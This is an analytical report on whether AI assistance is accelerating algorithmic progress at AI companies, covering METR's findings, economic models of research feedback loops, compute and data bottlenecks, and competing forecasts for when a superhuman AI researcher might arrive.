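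METR found no clear acceleration in the third field, optimisation, which most resembles AI research. It followed seven long-running efforts to make algorithms more efficient. Stockfish, a chess program, had gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, with no sign that the pace was increasing. Gurobi, a commercial program for scheduling and similar problems, became between 0.6% and 13% faster with each yearly release, and none of those gains was credited to AI. In the NanoGPT speedrun, five contributions came from AI but accounted for a fairly small share of the progress. An AI system cut the record for training a small image classifier by about 23%, not an unusually large improvement by past standards.

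METR found this puzzling, since optimisation has a clear test that is easy to run, and researchers had reported that language models could beat the best known results with little effort. One possibility is that people have spent much more on using AI to find vulnerabilities. Another is that some optimisation problems leave little room for improvement or are hard for language models in particular.

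Secrecy could also explain the difference. A company has no reason to publish a cheaper way of training its models, so the public record might miss the discoveries that matter most for self-improvement. The few improvements that companies have announced are modest. AlphaEvolve made one piece of Gemini's training code 23% faster, but this shortened the whole training process by only 1%. OpenAI says its models generate text more than 15% more efficiently because of work in which GPT-5.6 Sol launched and monitored a training process.

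Outsiders may also have weaker tools. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it limited the model's help with developing frontier language models, including work on pretraining and chip design. Competitors in public speedruns therefore have access only to a version that is worse at this kind of research than the ones Anthropic's staff can use.

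## Whether the gains would feed on themselves

METR thinks progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. Progress could now keep getting faster, settle at twice the old pace, or slow down again. Which happens depends on how much each improvement in AI adds to research, compared with how much harder the next improvement is to find.

### A loop that builds and one that fades

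Economists have a standard model for this kind of problem. Let *A* be algorithmic efficiency, so that when *A* doubles, a company can train an equally capable model with half the computing power. In a simple version,

growth rate of *A* = √(*L* × *E*) / *A*

where *L* is research labour and *E* is the computing power for experiments. The top of the fraction is research effort. Doubling both *L* and *E* doubles it, but doubling only one raises it by 41%. Dividing by *A* makes each advance harder to find than the last. Once efficiency has doubled, it takes twice the research effort to keep growing by the same percentage a year.

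So far, AI companies have met the growing need for research effort by hiring people and buying chips. If they stopped doing both and AI did all the research labour, each doubling of efficiency would still give a company more labour, because its agents would be cleverer or more of them could run on the same chips. If labour rises by a factor of *k*, research effort rises by a factor of √*k*, but the next doubling needs twice as much effort as the last. Progress therefore accelerates only if *k* is more than 4.

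| Labour after each doubling of efficiency | Strength of the loop, *x* | Months for each of five doublings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 times as much | 1.5 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 | 34 months |
| 4 times as much | 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 60 months |
| Twice as much | 0.5 | 12, 17, 24, 34, 48 | 135 months |

The strength *x* is the percentage by which research effort rises when efficiency rises by 1%. In the bottom row, the company has sixteen times as much labour for the fifth doubling as for the first, but the fifth still takes four times as long.

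A loop with a strength *x* below 1 can still speed up progress a lot if the company keeps hiring and buying chips at its usual rate. Every 1% of progress from the added staff and chips leads to another *x*%, which leads to another *x*²%, and so on, for a total of 1 + *x* + *x*² + … = 1/(1 − *x*) percent. With a strength of 0.5, the company would eventually settle at twice its old pace. So the loop that fades by itself in the table is strong enough to produce the doubling METR found.

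A steady doubling is therefore weak evidence that progress can sustain itself. A pace that keeps rising would be much better evidence, because the multiplier grows quickly as *x* approaches 1, from 5 when *x* is 0.8 to 10 when it is 0.9. If Anthropic's pace is still rising, its loop is stronger than the present doubling suggests.

### What the estimates give

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) analyse a more general version of this model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They ask when there would be a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI speeds up its own progress without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. They avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" because people use it in so many ways.

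They split the strength of the loop into three factors:

strength = return to research × research effort gained per index point × index points gained per unit of efficiency

They put the return to research at about 1, because efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. For the last factor, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which multiplying efficiency by 2.72 (one unit on a natural log scale) adds about 6.5 points. The strength therefore exceeds 1 if each index point adds more than 1/6.5, or about 15%, to research effort.

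The middle factor is the hardest to estimate. As a rough check, Cunningham and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and that Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift in spring 2026. That is about 9% a point, which gives the loop a strength of 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Labour is also only part of research, and if it counts for half, as in the simple model, the strength falls to 0.28.

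An average can hide a recent rise, though. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by a Chinese technology outlet, gives scores of 140.5 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 169.9 for Fable 5 and 181.8 for an unreleased model from September on Anthropic's own version of the index. If uplift was fourfold with Fable 5 and twelvefold, the informal figure Cotra cites, with the September model, then the gain per point rose from about 5% to 9%. The uplift figures are self-reports, matched only loosely to particular models. Still, they suggest that the loop has been getting stronger and was below the threshold this autumn.

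Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, distinguishes two ways better AI adds to research. More capable AI can do a larger share of the tasks, and more efficient AI gets more done per unit of computing on tasks it already does. Tadepalli finds that a self-sustaining acceleration needs both to improve fast enough, and that neither can make up for the other. Capability is probably improving fast enough, but efficiency is borderline. An acceleration occurred in 49% of simulations, and uncertainty about efficiency accounted for nearly half of the uncertainty in the outcome.

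### Why a spurt can run out

A loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it. Cunningham and colleagues consider the case where AI can improve only some parts of training. If two necessary steps each use half of the computing power and AI can improve only one, reducing that step's use to zero would only halve the total. Some steps also have a natural limit. Code that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

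AI is expected to help most with work that is easy to check, such as making models run faster, and less with work that is harder to check, such as designing new architectures. Agents' skill at checkable tasks could therefore start an acceleration in AI progress that ends once the remaining delays come from work that is hard to check.

In one METR experiment, agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, the small language model used in the public speedrun, and quickly ran into diminishing returns. The first improvements cost little, but progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Returns to human labour, at an estimated $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, fell much more slowly. The agents' result comes from a single run, and a stronger model might get further.

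An acceleration could also be narrow. AI might keep getting better at making algorithms efficient but improve much less at work that depends on scarce data or judgment. The loop requires only the skills that improve algorithms, so it could continue with little effect on most of the economy.

Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, two of the economists who built the model, list such bottlenecks in a note for METR (2026). They do not find the evidence for any of these bottlenecks overwhelming, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

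### From a doubling to ten times the labour

Cotra works in the opposite direction, using METR's doubling to infer how much AI must be helping researchers. That help must be far more than twofold, because labour affects progress only indirectly.

Overall capability depends on algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training compute, so their growth rates add. METR found no faster growth in training compute, so algorithms must account for all of the extra speed. If algorithmic improvements used to contribute a share *q* of overall progress, doubling the overall rate requires them to come 1 + 1/*q* times as fast. That is 3 times if *q* is a half and 2.5 times if it is two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it.

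Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter about equally, as in the simple model above. If computing power stays fixed, doubling research effort takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.

Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Cotra raises the estimate to perhaps ten times for this reason, and the simple model shows how uncertain that increase is. Suppose efficiency used to triple every year. After three months at twice that rate, researchers would need about seven times the labour to maintain the faster rate. After four months at two and a half times the old rate, they would need about nineteen times the labour.

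A tenfold uplift, taken literally like the fourfold figure from Anthropic's staff, means that each researcher does ten days' work in one. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have gained as much by hiring, however many people it took on.

The result depends most on the equal weighting of labour and experiments. If labour had a weight of two-thirds, improving algorithms two to three times as fast would take only 2.8 to 5.2 times the labour. With a weight of one-third, it would take 8 to 27 times the labour. Kwa gives labour more weight, which would imply a smaller uplift than Cotra's.

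Cotra's formula also assumes that labour can always substitute for computing power to some extent. If researchers can do little without more experiments, a better formula might be

research effort = 2 / (1/*L* + 1/*E*)

If both start at 1 and *E* stays fixed, multiplying labour by ten raises research effort to 1.82, and multiplying it by a million raises it to just below 2. Under this formula, AI labour alone could never have doubled the pace of algorithmic progress. So if METR is right about both the doubling and its cause, labour and computing power probably substitute for each other more easily than the formula assumes.

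Direct evidence on this question is poor. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data from 2014 to 2024 on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to estimate how well compute and research labor can replace each other. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive.

Cotra's large number is an impressive measure of how useful AI has become, but it is less encouraging about further acceleration. If it took ten times the labour to double overall progress, a second doubling would take about five times as much again, and more if the problems got harder. AI could keep transforming the work of individual researchers while the company's pace rose much more slowly.

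### How far chips hold progress back

Both sides of the dispute over computing power can find support in what Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026. He said that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities, but that computing power is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research. According to 机器之心, most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding that number in any single training run.

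These statements are compatible because the final training run uses only a small part of a company's chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that such runs took 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, while experiments took the other 90%. Kaplan's statement is therefore evidence against the view that better models need ever larger training runs, but not against the view that progress needs ever more experiments. Algorithms have improved rapidly while the world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, so their progress doesn't show what researchers could achieve with a fixed supply.

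Agents also compete with experiments for chips, because a chip running an agent cannot also train a trial model. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents grew a hundredfold in the six months to July 2026. The company evidently thought the agents were worth the compute.

Some algorithmic gains may depend on computing power. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a design that multiplies training efficiency by 1.1 in a small run and by 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. A company that compared its methods before and after such an increase would credit the whole gain to the algorithm, although most of it came from having more chips. That part of the gain would not recur if the supply of chips were fixed.

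Davidson accepts that this weakens the case for a software-driven explosion, but thinks the effect is small. Companies probably measure algorithmic progress every few months, and their computing power doesn't grow much in that time. Researchers may also have favoured methods that work well at large scale because they expected to have more chips. With a fixed supply, they could look for methods that make better use of small runs.

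Data could be another limit. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) estimate from their small-scale tests that improvements in data made pretraining 12 times more efficient between 2019 and 2025, compared with 3.7 times for better models. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that filtering data gives a one-time boost. They are more hopeful about data for later stages of training, including practice environments, which AI could help build.

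The supply of chips can also grow, because better models bring in revenue and investment that pay for more of them. This second loop is slower than the first, because building a data centre takes longer than rewriting a training program.

Even people who expect an intelligence explosion soon think computing power matters a great deal. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies spend at most 15% of their computing power on capabilities research, a cut of more than three-quarters from the 64% in their example of current use. They roughly estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay the explosion by a year. For someone who expects the explosion in 2027, that would at least double the wait from the cap's start.

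### The same evidence, different dates

On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its assessment, Lifland and colleagues brought their forecasts forward considerably. All of them now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given a 50% chance of such a researcher before 2029. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to outdo top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

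They used several methods:

| What they extended into the future | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| The recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift reported by staff | Mid-2028 |
| Levels of automation in Anthropic's research | Late 2027 |
| The growing uplift from each index point | July or December 2027 |
| Their full model, fitted to a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI | February 2027 |

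The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because METR's report influenced the forecasts more than anything else did. METR also would not have been surprised by a speed-up of only 1.3. Even with Kokotajlo's assumptions, the full model had assigned less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that METR's report implies for November. Lifland and colleagues could not reach strong conclusions about why the model had been wrong.

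The first three methods leave out any further acceleration from automation and still give dates in 2027 or 2028. So a superhuman AI researcher could arrive soon even if the feedback loop is weak, as long as research taste keeps improving at its recent rate. The full model's median case assumes that AI matched a typical researcher's taste in September 2026. That date seems early, given how poorly Claude Fable 5 did at choosing between research proposals.

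Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Full automation is probably a broader milestone than a superhuman AI researcher, so the gap between 2027 and 2040 exaggerates the disagreement. Patel reports that Erdil sees around a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts the same outcome above 50%.

People can accept METR's doubling and still arrive at very different dates, because they disagree about how far AI has to go and how the pace will change. Suppose that in December 2026 AI is either 3 or 10 years from some milestone at the old pace:

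| Pace from now on | 3 years away at the old pace | 10 years away at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| Falls back to the old pace | End of 2029 | End of 2036 |
| Stays at twice the old pace | Mid-2028 | End of 2031 |
| Starts at twice the old pace and doubles every year | Early 2028 | Mid-2029 |

The strength of the loop matters much more for the date of a distant milestone than for a close one, where it hardly changes the date. Erdil doubts that a fixed pool of chips could support the many rounds of improvement needed to reach a distant milestone quickly. Cotra finds that simply extending a compounding acceleration gives superintelligence within a year.

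For 2027, Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.
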